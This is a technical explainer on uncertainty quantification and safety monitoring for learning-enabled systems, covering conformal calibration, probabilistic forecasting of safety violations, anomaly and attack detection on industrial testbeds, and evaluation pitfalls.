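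In the car and pedestrian simulation, with a 90% target, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero. Recalibrating each round without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered later. This probably happened because the car at first kept so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The errors were small, so the next radius was too small, and the car then came close enough to make the pedestrian move aside.

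The quadcopter results are less informative because all the methods that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared were safe in every run. The radius fell to about 1 metre and coverage stayed above 90%. The five other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little. With κ = 0.6, the multiplier is 3, so the proof did not guarantee the convergence seen in the simulation.

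The 2026 paper applies the same update to control barrier functions. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, κ was 0.3 and the target was again 90%. Coverage was 66.8% after a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration but no allowance, and 99.8% with the allowance, so the margin in the last case was larger than necessary. No run hit an obstacle under any of the three methods, so the loss of coverage did not make the system unsafe in this maze. Single calibration also did well in a test on an inverted pendulum. Coverage below the target is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure danger, because the harm the circle does depends on the system.

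### Margins for teams of robots

In a team, each robot's errors depend on what the others do, so errors from the same mission are not independent cases. Cherenson and Panagou therefore reduce each mission to one score for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones. If four of five robots have to stay within their margins, the score is found by taking each robot's largest error and choosing the fourth smallest of the five. Three hundred missions then count as 300 cases, however many robots took part. The guarantee is weaker for any one robot. With 90% coverage of missions, a robot picked at random has at least a 0.9 × 4/5 = 72% probability of staying within its margin.

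The margins for all classes change together because a drone's margin can affect the ground vehicles' paths. Each new margin must cover the calibrated error plus κ times the combined change in all the margins. If no set of margins satisfies this, the team returns to its cautious starting values. The robots calculate the result by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and this gives a valid upper limit even if they stop before agreeing on an exact value.

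In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, with 500 missions per round and a 90% coverage target, coverage after five rounds was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. Using margins reduced the average of the largest position errors from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres but slightly increased the typical error. For this task, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ values of 0.11 and 0.32 for the two classes from the equations of motion.

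They also simulated robots moving in formation around obstacles. Without the allowance for changing margins, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. Coverage also fell below the target in later rounds when each drone calibrated on its own. They used κ values of 9.4 and 10.3 in these simulations but did not derive them. With κ near 10, a margin can close at most about a tenth of the gap to its calibrated value in each round, and it can grow only by returning to its starting value.

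All these experiments were simulations, and the guarantees in each round depend on a trustworthy κ. Nobody knows exactly how strongly a pedestrian can react to a car. For the runway camera, κ could be very large, since the network's error might jump when a small turn takes a marking out of view. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then also depends on that estimate. A large κ also makes the radius shrink slowly. If κ were 10, a radius of 2 metres with a calibrated value of 0.8 metres would shrink only to 1.89 metres in the first round.

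Engineers need κ only if a new controller has to be safe before anyone has tried it. If they can test on a closed runway, they can fix the controller and its margin, collect fresh runs under that controller, and check how often the errors stay within the margin. Because the controller no longer changes, the ordinary guarantee applies to later runs in the same conditions. The same test costs less in a simulator, but its result holds for the real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated errors match the real ones.

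## Probabilistic forecasting of safety violations

The methods described so far estimate how uncertain a network's output is at the moment it appears. To slow down or stop in time, the aircraft's software also needs to estimate where the aircraft will be a few seconds later. A probabilistic forecast is a prediction given as a probability distribution over future values, such as the safety metric y = |d| − 5 one, two and three seconds ahead. (Some forecasts concern the time until an event instead, as a later section describes for lifts.)

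A point forecast with an error bar contains less information than a probabilistic forecast. Suppose a model predicts that the aircraft will be 3.8 metres from the centreline in three seconds, and 95% of its past errors were smaller than 1 metre. The error bar then runs from 2.8 to 4.8 metres, whether the sky is grey or there is glare. It is also symmetrical, even when large errors away from the centreline are much more likely than large errors towards it. A probabilistic forecast can be wider in glare and extend further on the dangerous side.

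Forecasting a violation also differs from detecting a current problem. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* evaluates alarms based on a driving network's current uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. This score does not reflect how much room the vehicle has left before a violation. High uncertainty may be harmless when the vehicle is half a metre from the centreline, while even a small error may be harmful at 4.8 metres. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car whose network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, which does no harm if the car keeps a safe distance.

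### Step by step or all at once

An iterative model predicts only the next time step, adds the prediction to the history as if it were a measurement, and repeats. It can forecast any number of steps, but its errors accumulate. If each prediction places the aircraft another 0.1 metres too close to the centreline, the forecast is off by 0.3 metres after three steps and 1.2 metres after twelve.

The predicted spread can also be wrong. If the aircraft's position changes every second by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the standard deviation after 12 seconds should be 0.3 × √12 = 1.04 metres. But a model that adds only its median prediction to the history treats the eleventh position as known, so it still gives 0.3 metres for the twelfth. It is better to draw a random value from the predicted distribution at each step, add that value to the history, and repeat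 the whole forecast to get many possible paths.

A direct model, also called sequence-to-sequence, outputs the whole horizon at once. It never uses its own predictions as inputs, so errors in earlier steps do not feed into later ones, although later steps are still harder to predict. Engineers have to choose the horizon before training. Many direct models give separate quantiles for each step, which do not show whether errors at different steps tend to occur together.

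### Three intervals and one path

Suppose a model gives a 95% interval for each of the next three seconds. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%. Together, the three intervals guarantee only 85% coverage of the whole path. Coverage would be about 86% if the misses were independent and 95% if they always happened together.

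Separate intervals are enough for a decision that depends on a single moment, but a safety requirement that must hold throughout needs a band that contains the whole path with the stated probability. The simplest method, used in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), is to divide the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For 95% coverage over three steps, each interval then needs 98.3% coverage. This requires at least 59 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single 95% interval, and a horizon of twelve steps requires at least 239. The band is also wider than necessary if errors persist from one second to the next.

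*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids the division by calibrating on the largest error along the path.

1. For each calibration run, record the error R_t at every step t of the forecast.
2. Divide each error by a scale s_t for that step, because later errors are usually larger.
3. Keep only the largest of these ratios, so that each run contributes one number.
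4. Apply split conformal prediction to these numbers to get a threshold C.
5. Give the band a half-width of C × s_t at step t.

If the largest ratio is at most C, every error is within its half-width, so the probability that the largest ratio is at most C is also the probability that the band covers the whole path. Without the scales, errors at the third second would dominate and make the band needlessly wide at the first. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the scales by optimisation on a separate set of runs, because choosing them on the calibration runs would undermine the guarantee.

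For example, suppose the errors are normal with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, and rise and fall together. With plenty of calibration runs, the largest-error method gives half-widths of 0.39, 0.78 and 1.18 metres. Dividing the miss rate gives 0.48, 0.96 and 1.44 metres. These are 22% wider, and over twelve steps they would be 46% wider. If the errors were independent, the two methods would give almost the same band.

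The guarantee requires whole runs to be exchangeable, and it covers one forecast per run. To cover every forecast in a run, a monitor that issues one every second would have to calibrate on the largest ratio over all of them. The coverage is also an average over situations. In one simulation in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), bands with a 90% target covered 92% of paths overall but only 68% in one region of the data. Calibrating on similar past cases reduced such differences, but where few similar cases exist, a single extreme error can make the band very wide.

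### Forecasting the safety metric

Sharifi and colleagues built a monitor that forecasts the safety metric itself from the learned component's recent outputs, the operating conditions, and the metric's recent values. The monitor needs a measurement of the true distance during operation, but it doesn't need access to the component's weights or training data. They chose a three-second horizon because that is roughly the minimum time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 miles per hour.

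They compared four forecasting models:

- **DeepAR** is iterative and uses a recurrent network, which processes the history one step at a time. It cannot use the learned component's outputs, so it served as a baseline.
- **Seq2Seq** is a plain direct model.
- **MQCNN** is a direct model that summarises the history with a convolutional network and outputs several quantiles.
- **The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT)** is a direct model that learns which past steps matter most for each forecast. It trains with the pinball loss.

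The first case study simulated the taxiing aircraft in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its camera network was TinyTaxiNet, an open-source substitute for a Boeing network that Sharifi and colleagues could not obtain. They simulated 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each, varying the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Besides the 5-metre limit, the aircraft had to keep its heading within 5 degrees of the centreline. The second case study was a lane-keeping car in a driving simulator, whose network turns camera images into steering angles. Its dataset came from an earlier study and was less than 1% as large, with 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds in clear weather, fog, rain and snow.

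Sharifi and colleagues scored each quantile by its quantile risk, which is twice the total pinball loss divided by the total absolute value of the metric. At the median, this equals the average error relative to the average size of the metric. Lower is better, but scores for different quantiles are not comparable with each other. These are averages over 30 training repetitions:

| Model | Aircraft distance, median | 99.5% quantile | Aircraft heading, median | 99.5% quantile | Car, median | 99.5% quantile |
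|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.841 | 0.330 | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| DeepAR | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.732 | 0.086 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| MQCNN | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.705 | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.028 |
| TFT | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.379 | 0.049 | 0.226 | 0.023 |

On the aircraft dataset, which was large, TFT was best or joint best at every quantile. On the much smaller car dataset, the best model depended on the quantile. DeepAR was best at the median and below, but TFT was best at the 95% and 97.5% quantiles. At 99.5%, the differences among the three direct models were not statistically significant. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the shortage of data affected TFT most because transformers usually need more of it. Choosing a model for the car by its median error would have ruled out TFT, even though it was best at predicting violations.

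When they extended the horizon to 12 seconds for the aircraft, DeepAR predicted violations best, despite the usual concern about accumulating errors. But it was slower, taking 10 milliseconds or more with longer histories, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the direct models. No model performed as well at 12 seconds as TFT did at three.

### Missed violations and false alarms

The monitor raises an alarm if the chosen quantile of the metric is zero or higher at any of the next three seconds. For a single moment, a 95% quantile of zero or higher means that the chance of a violation is at least 5%. Suppose the forecast is normal with a mean of −1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so the chance of a violation is 2.3%. The 95% quantile is then −0.18 metres, which does not trigger an alarm, but the 99.5% quantile is +0.29 metres, which does. About 98% of alarms raised on such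 forecasts would be false. A higher quantile therefore catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

The rule uses a separate quantile for each second, so it has the same weakness as the three intervals. Even with a perfectly calibrated 95% quantile and no alarm, the chance of a violation within the next three seconds could be almost 15%. Engineers could avoid this by forecasting the metric's largest value over the horizon, which is all the alarm depends on.

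The trade-off is clear in the results for TFT. Each case is one three-second window.

| Quantile | Distance: missed | False alarms | Heading: missed | False alarms | Car: missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 729 | 348 | 867 | 345 | 56 | 13 |
| 95% | 131 | 1,677 | 420 | 1,753 | 12 | 55 |
| 97.5% | 78 | 2,190 | 326 | 2,386 | 8 | 67 |
| 99.5% | 17 | 4,026 | 154 | 4,809 | 2 | 97 |

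At the 99.5% quantile, TFT predicted nearly all the distance violations, and 92% of its alarms were correct. DeepAR predicted as many, but only 71% of its alarms were correct. On the car, TFT and MQCNN both predicted 98.5% of violations, but only 60% of TFT's alarms and 46% of MQCNN's were correct. Heading violations were much harder to predict. TFT predicted 93% of them, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. The other models predicted between 56% and 75%.

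Raising the quantile also brings diminishing returns. For heading, going from the median to the 95% quantile added about three false alarms for each additional violation caught. Going from 97.5% to 99.5% added about 14. That last increase is worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible if the violation can injure someone and the alarm only delays a flight.

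The distance results probably make forecasting look easier than it is. In many runs, the aircraft kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. The published figures imply that about 49,000 test windows contained a distance violation, or 47 for each run that had any, although the test part of an average run lasted only 40 seconds. Most of these violations must therefore have been already under way when the forecast was made, and a monitor that receives recent values of the metric can predict them by assuming nothing will change. Sharifi and colleagues did not compare their models with that rule. Heading violations occupied only about five windows per affected run, so they are a better test of early warning.

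The study also tested the models on the last 20% of each run after training them on earlier parts of the same runs. The results therefore do not show how well the monitor would work in a run under conditions absent from the training data. Even within these runs, its accuracy on distance was lowest on cloudy afternoons. The study does support using a high quantile instead of the median, since this sharply reduced missed violations on all three requirements.

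### Later monitors

The distributions in that study mainly describe aleatoric uncertainty, so they may not widen in unfamiliar conditions. *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Roza and Mata, 2025) forecasts a car's lane deviation and estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The paper uses a transformer that takes sequences of sensor and control data as input. It tests 24 variants in the CARLA driving simulator, with and without ensembles and calibration after training.

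The calibrated variants had an expected normalised calibration error below 0.03, so their predicted standard deviations differed from the typical errors by less than 3% on average. Uncalibrated variants gave narrower distributions but were overconfident, while ensembles were more robust but took much more computation. The low calibration error is encouraging, but it measures how well the predicted spread matches the errors, while an alarm depends on the tail of the predicted distribution.

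*Safety Monitoring for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) handles unfamiliar conditions by predicting violations from forecast trajectories, adjusting the prediction regions with adaptive conformal prediction, and continuing to train the forecaster so that the regions do not become too wide. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) also studies monitors that continue to learn, in this case for robot policies. In a test with new random seeds, its main monitor had about a 75% chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one on the same task, and four other monitors did as well or better. This level of performance is useful for deciding which runs a person should watch, but too weak for triggering an automatic stop.

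The required warning time varies greatly between systems. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) aims to warn only 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a limit, which could be enough for an automatic response but not for a pilot. It uses 50 unsafe simulated runs. With 50 independent runs, ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

### General-purpose forecasting models

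An engineer with as little data as in the car study might prefer a time series foundation model, which is trained on many kinds of data and can forecast a new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* (Adler, Chang et al., 2025) tested five such models on six datasets, including heart rates and crime counts. The gap between stated and observed frequencies was about 5 percentage points or less on all but one dataset, smaller than for two established methods. But over long horizons, the iterative forecasts were consistently overconfident. Drawing many random paths helped, but models that forecast the whole horizon directly tended to be better calibrated and took less computation.

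That study covered only quantiles from 10% to 90%, and averages can hide large errors. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets and found that the average calibration error was 40% higher when measured separately for each step ahead. One model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds were almost perfectly calibrated overall because errors at different times of day cancelled out, but their coverage was off by up to 38 percentage points at particular steps.

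Errors in high and low predictions also cancelled out. In another set of traffic forecasts, 29% of the true values exceeded the predicted 90% quantile when that quantile was among the lowest fifth, but only 4% did when it was among the highest fifth. The same pattern in a safety metric would be dangerous, because violations would occur more often than predicted when the forecast looked safe. Neither study included a vehicle's safety metric, so engineers would have to check for such errors in their own runs, separately for each second ahead and for low and high forecasts.

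Recalibration has to cover the quantile that triggers the alarm. For four of the models, the coverage of the 99% quantile was off by an average of 5.3 percentage points before recalibration. A common recalibration method raised this error to 10.6 points when fitted only to quantiles from 10% to 90%, because it cannot extrapolate into the tail. Including the 99% quantile in the fit reduced the error to 1.7 points, which is still large for a quantile that the true value should exceed only 1% of the time.

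## Anomalies, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

Engineers can also compare a forecast with current measurements to look for anomalies. If a model predicted that the aircraft would now be 2 metres from the centreline and the instruments show 4 metres, something may have gone wrong. The cause could be a gust, a broken sensor or deliberate manipulation, and each calls for a different response.

### Five conditions that can occur separately

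High predictive uncertainty means the predicted distribution is wide. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the network's training data. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the system's normal pattern, whatever the cause. A fault is a defect in a component, and an attack is deliberate interference. Each of these five can occur without the others, although people often treat them as the same thing.

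| Condition | Example without the others |
|---|---|
| High predictive uncertainty | In thick fog, which was common in training, the network correctly reports a wide range of distances. |
| Out-of-distribution input | A new hangar appears in the picture, but the network's estimate is confident and correct. |
| Anomaly | Air traffic control holds the aircraft for 20 minutes, far longer than usual, and everything works. |
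| Fault | A backup brake pump has seized, but nothing has needed it yet. |
| Attack | Someone adds 0.3 metres to the satellite position, which is within the receiver's normal scatter. The picture looks familiar and no part is broken. |

The long hold, the seized pump and the falsified position would not affect an uncertainty estimate for the camera network, because none of them changes the pictures.

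These conditions can also occur together. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an attack on a water treatment plant that falsified a tank's level readings and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow. The attack also became an anomaly once the water rose too high. A faulty level sensor stuck at a low value could produce the same readings, so engineers may need other evidence, such as network logs, to identify the cause. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) mentions a defence for factories that combines machine learning with physics-based models to separate expected anomalies from attacks.

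### How detectors score new data

Most detectors score each reading, or each short window of readings, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them.

1. Train the autoencoder on normal data only.
2. Compress and rebuild each new window.
3. Take the squared difference between the window and its reconstruction as the score.
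4. Set the threshold so that, for example, 1% of held-back normal windows exceed it.

If two sensors always moved together in the training data, an autoencoder can store one number for both, and it will rebuild their readings badly when they diverge. But a large network may also rebuild abnormal data well. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when manipulations resemble ordinary noise.

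Another approach is to model where normal data lie. The Mahalanobis distance does this with a single average and covariance. A Gaussian mixture model instead describes normal data as several bell-shaped clusters, perhaps one for taxiing straight and one for turning, and scores features z by −log p(z). A point halfway between two clusters then gets a high score even if it is close to the overall average.

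Epistemic uncertainty can serve as a score too. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, tested this on a twin that estimates a nuclear reactor's peak fuel temperature. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on simulated pump failures and evaluated it on 14 other simulated accidents. With the uncertainty threshold set so that 99% of the training data fell below it, the detector accepted no prediction with an error above 1.5 °C, but it rejected 31% of the accurate predictions. A much higher threshold accepted three inaccurate predictions and rejected only 1.5% of the accurate ones. Wang and colleagues chose the higher threshold using the same 14 accidents, so its result is probably optimistic. They also defined unfamiliar data by the size of the prediction error. This suits an operator deciding whether to trust a temperature, but it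 does not test whether the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs for which the network's prediction is accurate.

For a quantity that changes over time, engineers can compare each measurement with a forecast.

1. Forecast the next reading as a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Take the measurement y.
3. Calculate the scaled residual z = (y − μ) / σ.
4. Raise an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3, for example.

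Suppose the measured position differs from the forecast by 0.9 metres, and z is that difference divided by σ. Under a grey sky, with σ = 0.25 metres, z is 3.6 and the alarm sounds. In glare, with σ = 1.5 metres, z is 0.6 and it does not. Dividing by σ helps only if σ is well calibrated, because an over-confident forecast causes false alarms and an over-cautious one causes real problems to be missed.

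With several sensors, the score becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals from zero, computed using their covariance during normal operation. If two residuals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, residuals of +1 and +1 score about 1, while +1 and −1 score 20. Each residual in the second pair is within its usual range, but the two rarely differ by that much.

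Small, persistent deviations are easier to detect if the software adds them up. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, updates a total g at every step:

g ← max(0, g + z − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running total, g, of how far readings rise above the forecast, measured in standard deviations. At each step it adds the new deviation, subtracts an allowance k, and resets g to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a constant upward shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten steps, although a single reading that far from the forecast would be unremarkable. A second total tracks negative deviations in the same way.

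### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one window in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalous windows (its recall) and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones. In a million windows, it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal windows. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%.

With one window every ten seconds, an operator would get about 86 false alarms a day and less than one correct alarm. Better recall would hardly help. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve this if false alarms were independent, but glare or a worn sensor will often trigger both. An alarm still raises the probability of an anomaly from 0.01% to 1%, which may justify a quick automatic check, though rarely an emergency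 stop.

### Water testbeds and generous scoring

Many researchers test their detectors on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution), two testbeds with real industrial equipment. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives most of the figures below, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) gives the numbers of attacks.

| | SWaT | WADI |
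|---|---|---|
| Variables | 51 | 123 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days |
| Operation with attacks | 4 days | 2 days |
| Attacks | 36 | 15 |
| Share of test records under attack | 12.1% | 5.8% |

The detector with 1% precision in the previous example would have 93% precision on SWaT and 86% on WADI, only because attacks are so common in these datasets. High precision on a testbed is therefore weak evidence of high precision in a plant where attacks are rare.

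Most of the attack time in SWaT also comes from one episode. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports a filtration disruption of 10 hours, and the attacks total only about 15 hours at one record per second. A detector that flagged only this episode would miss every other attack but still have a recall of 66%. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), would be 0.79.

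Point adjustment can inflate scores much further. If a detector flags any record during an attack, this rule counts every record of that attack as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the reasoning, which is that an operator who gets one alarm can examine the whole episode. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) adds that the rule ignores delays in detection.

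Even random guessing can score well under point adjustment. Suppose a program flags 1% of SWaT's test records at random. Its F1 score without adjustment is about 0.02. But most attacks last hundreds of records, so the program will almost certainly flag at least one record in each. The adjustment then raises recall to nearly 100%. False alarms still cover only 1% of the normal records, so precision rises to about 93% and F1 to about 0.96.

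Kim and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in 2022, and researchers have since proposed several replacements. One counts an attack as detected only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements with random detectors on 250 time series that each contain one anomaly. A single random run rarely came close to the best real detector under any of the new measures. But when Lyu ran 41 random attempts and kept the best, it reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on 98% of the series under affiliation F1, a popular measure. Under measures based on precision and recall, this happened on at most 14% of the series. Lyu therefore recommends these measures and asks researchers to report single runs or disclose how many they tried.

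### Comparing a plant with its digital twin

A digital twin can supply the expected behaviour for a residual detector. *AgenticTwin* (2026) describes the common design, in which machine learning and physical rules together estimate the system's state and the detector looks for deviations from it. For example, if a tank has a base of 4 square metres and the flow meters show 2 cubic metres an hour more water entering than leaving, the level should rise by half a metre an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, the sensor or a flow meter may be wrong, the tank may be leaking, or the twin may be wrong.

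*Digital Twin-based Anomaly Detection with Curriculum Learning in Cyber-physical Systems* (Xu, Ali and Yue, 2023) presents LATTICE, an early detector of this kind. Its twin includes a timed automaton, which models the plant's states and when it can move between them. The automaton labels live data, and a neural network learns from these labels to recognise attacks. LATTICE uses curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones.

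Xu and colleagues compared LATTICE with their earlier digital twin, ATTAIN, and two detectors without a twin on five datasets, including SWaT and WADI. LATTICE's F1 scores were 0.9% to 2.7% better than the best earlier results. The smallest gain was on SWaT, where the difference from ATTAIN (p = 0.011) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01. All four detectors found every test attack on SWaT and WADI, but there were only eight on SWaT and three on WADI. The other 33 SWaT attacks and 12 WADI attacks were in the training data, so the tests do not show how well LATTICE would detect an unfamiliar attack.

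Some of the same researchers worked with the train manufacturer Alstom on a detector for lost data packets in train control networks. These networks carry signals such as whether the train is standing still, which the door controls need. *KDDT* (Xu, Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes a twin that predicts the next packet from the content and order of earlier ones. Labelled examples of packet loss were scarce, so the researchers used knowledge distillation. They trained a larger "teacher" network on ordinary packets, then trained the twin to produce internal numbers similar to the teacher's.

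The data came from two recordings of 20 and 7 minutes, with 122 and 21 incidents in the test portions.

| F1 score | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Without distillation | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Without the twin's model of the network | 0.809 | 0.789 |

The full detector found every incident, where finding one means correctly classifying at least half of its abnormal packets. But Xu and colleagues compared it only with reduced versions of itself. Packet loss makes certain signals drop abruptly to zero and then recover, so a simple rule that detects such drops would have been an obvious baseline. About a quarter of the test packets were abnormal. The results on the first recording imply a false alarm rate of about 2.7%, so if only one packet in 10,000 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 290 would be correct.

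Two detectors from 2026 learn from normal data only, so they do not need examples of attacks. Kreso and colleagues use a Kalman filter as the twin and compare the last 60 residuals with their normal distribution. For one sensor, the score is

D = ½ [s²/σ² − 1 + m²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²)]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the recent residuals, and σ is the normal standard deviation. A shift of half a standard deviation is invisible in one reading, but the average of 60 independent readings would differ from zero by almost four standard errors. With several sensors, the method also detects changes in how their residuals vary together.

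The method's F1 score was 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, compared with 0.825 and 0.602 for TranAD, a transformer. Flagging only the ten-hour episode in SWaT would score 0.79, so the method's slightly higher score is little evidence of how many separate attacks it caught. On WADI, it missed about half of the attack records. Its clearest advantage is speed. Each step takes 0.12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 75 milliseconds for TranAD.

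Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, asked whether detection still works if the twin receives its data late. Their twin forecasts sensor readings up to ten steps ahead. A Gaussian mixture model scores the size and growth of the residuals, and CUSUM adds up the scores. Besides SWaT, they used HAI, an industrial testbed with a boiler and a turbine, and BATADAL, a simulated water network.

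| Data | Twin's view | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Clean | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 22 steps |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 1.65% | 26 steps |
| HAI | Clean | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 28 steps |
| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 1.67% | 44 steps |
| BATADAL | Clean | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 10 steps |
| BATADAL | Late | 4 of 5 | 1.67% | 12 steps |

With late data, the detector may appear to catch attacks simply because it raises alarms so often. This is a simpler explanation than the one Kampourakis and colleagues suggest, that late data can make attacks more visible. They define the false alarm rate as how often the detector enters an alarm state in normal operation, so 1.67% means one new alarm every 60 steps. Each alarm lasts 10 steps and is followed by a pause of 50, so this appears to be the highest rate the settings allow. A timer that raised an alarm every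 60 steps without using any data would also "detect" every attack of at least 60 steps, with an average delay of about 30. The clean HAI result is better evidence that the detector responds to attacks. There it raised a false alarm about every 208 steps, and the reported delay was 28 steps. A timer at that rate would take about 100 steps on average to coincide with a long attack.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

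Engineers usually set an alarm threshold by how often normal data exceed it. This controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee that attacks will be detected, because an attacker can choose the size and timing of a manipulation. An attacker who knows a fixed threshold knows roughly how much they can change the data without triggering an alarm.

Suppose the aircraft steers by a position reading, and the detector raises an alarm when the reading is more than three standard deviations from an independent forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, an attacker could hide a constant shift of up to about 0.9 metres. The aircraft would settle about that far from the centreline, well within its 5-metre limit. If glare raised the standard deviation to 2 metres, the hidden shift could reach 6 metres, which is beyond the limit. Scaling the alarm threshold by uncertainty reduces false alarms in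 glare, but it also lets an attacker hide a larger shift. Engineers should therefore calculate the worst harm an undetected manipulation could do, as well as the detection rate on past attacks.

CUSUM makes a lasting shift harder to hide. With k = 0.5, any constant shift of more than half a standard deviation will eventually trigger an alarm, although a brief, larger one may not. The twin's forecast must also not depend on the falsified reading. If a twin corrects itself by a tenth of each residual, a false offset of 1 metre leaves a residual of only 0.12 metres after 20 readings, because the twin has moved towards the false data. A separate sensor that the attacker cannot reach would still reveal the offset. Kampourakis and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the twin, and acknowledge that detection becomes much harder if both the plant and the twin are compromised.

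### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate without changing the prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that raised a network's confidence when it was wrong and lowered it when it was right. The predicted categories stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. Under the strongest attack on one network, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. The method also worked against deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It did not require access to the target network's weights, but it did require the correct label for each photograph, which limits its use on a large scale.

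Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, distinguish attacks that lower the stated uncertainty from attacks that raise it. On the runway, an attack that lowered it could remove the safety margin when the aircraft needs it, while one that raised it could make the aircraft stop repeatedly. They found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause large errors, also narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce. The resulting networks are less confident in general. Nearly all the work they reviewed concerns aleatoric uncertainty, so less is known about attacks on epistemic estimates, but *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that imperceptible changes made leading methods fail on unfamiliar inputs.

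Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to attacks because manipulated inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that minimal changes to an input can undermine the coverage guarantee, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents an attack that makes the prediction sets as large as possible. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes calibrating on manipulated inputs, which makes predictions more robust to later attacks.

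Another defence is to limit how much a small change in the input can change the network's output, and to widen the interval by that amount, as engineers can for other bounded shifts. The guarantee then holds only if the attacker makes small changes, and someone who can paint a false line on the runway is not limited to those.

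## System-level uncertainty, from a network's error to a hazard

System-level uncertainty is doubt about whether a whole system will meet a safety requirement, such as keeping the taxiing aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline. It differs from doubt about one network's output because a network's error is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hazard (a situation in which the system could injure someone). A strong gust can push the aircraft over its limit while every distance estimate is correct. But a 4-metre error on a single image makes the steering software move the aircraft only 0.4 metres too far before the next image arrives.

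### Errors that cancel and errors that last

The 0.4 metres comes from the simplified model of the aircraft, in which each step corrects a tenth of the estimated distance. If x is the aircraft's position and e is the network's error, then

next x = x − 0.1(x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e

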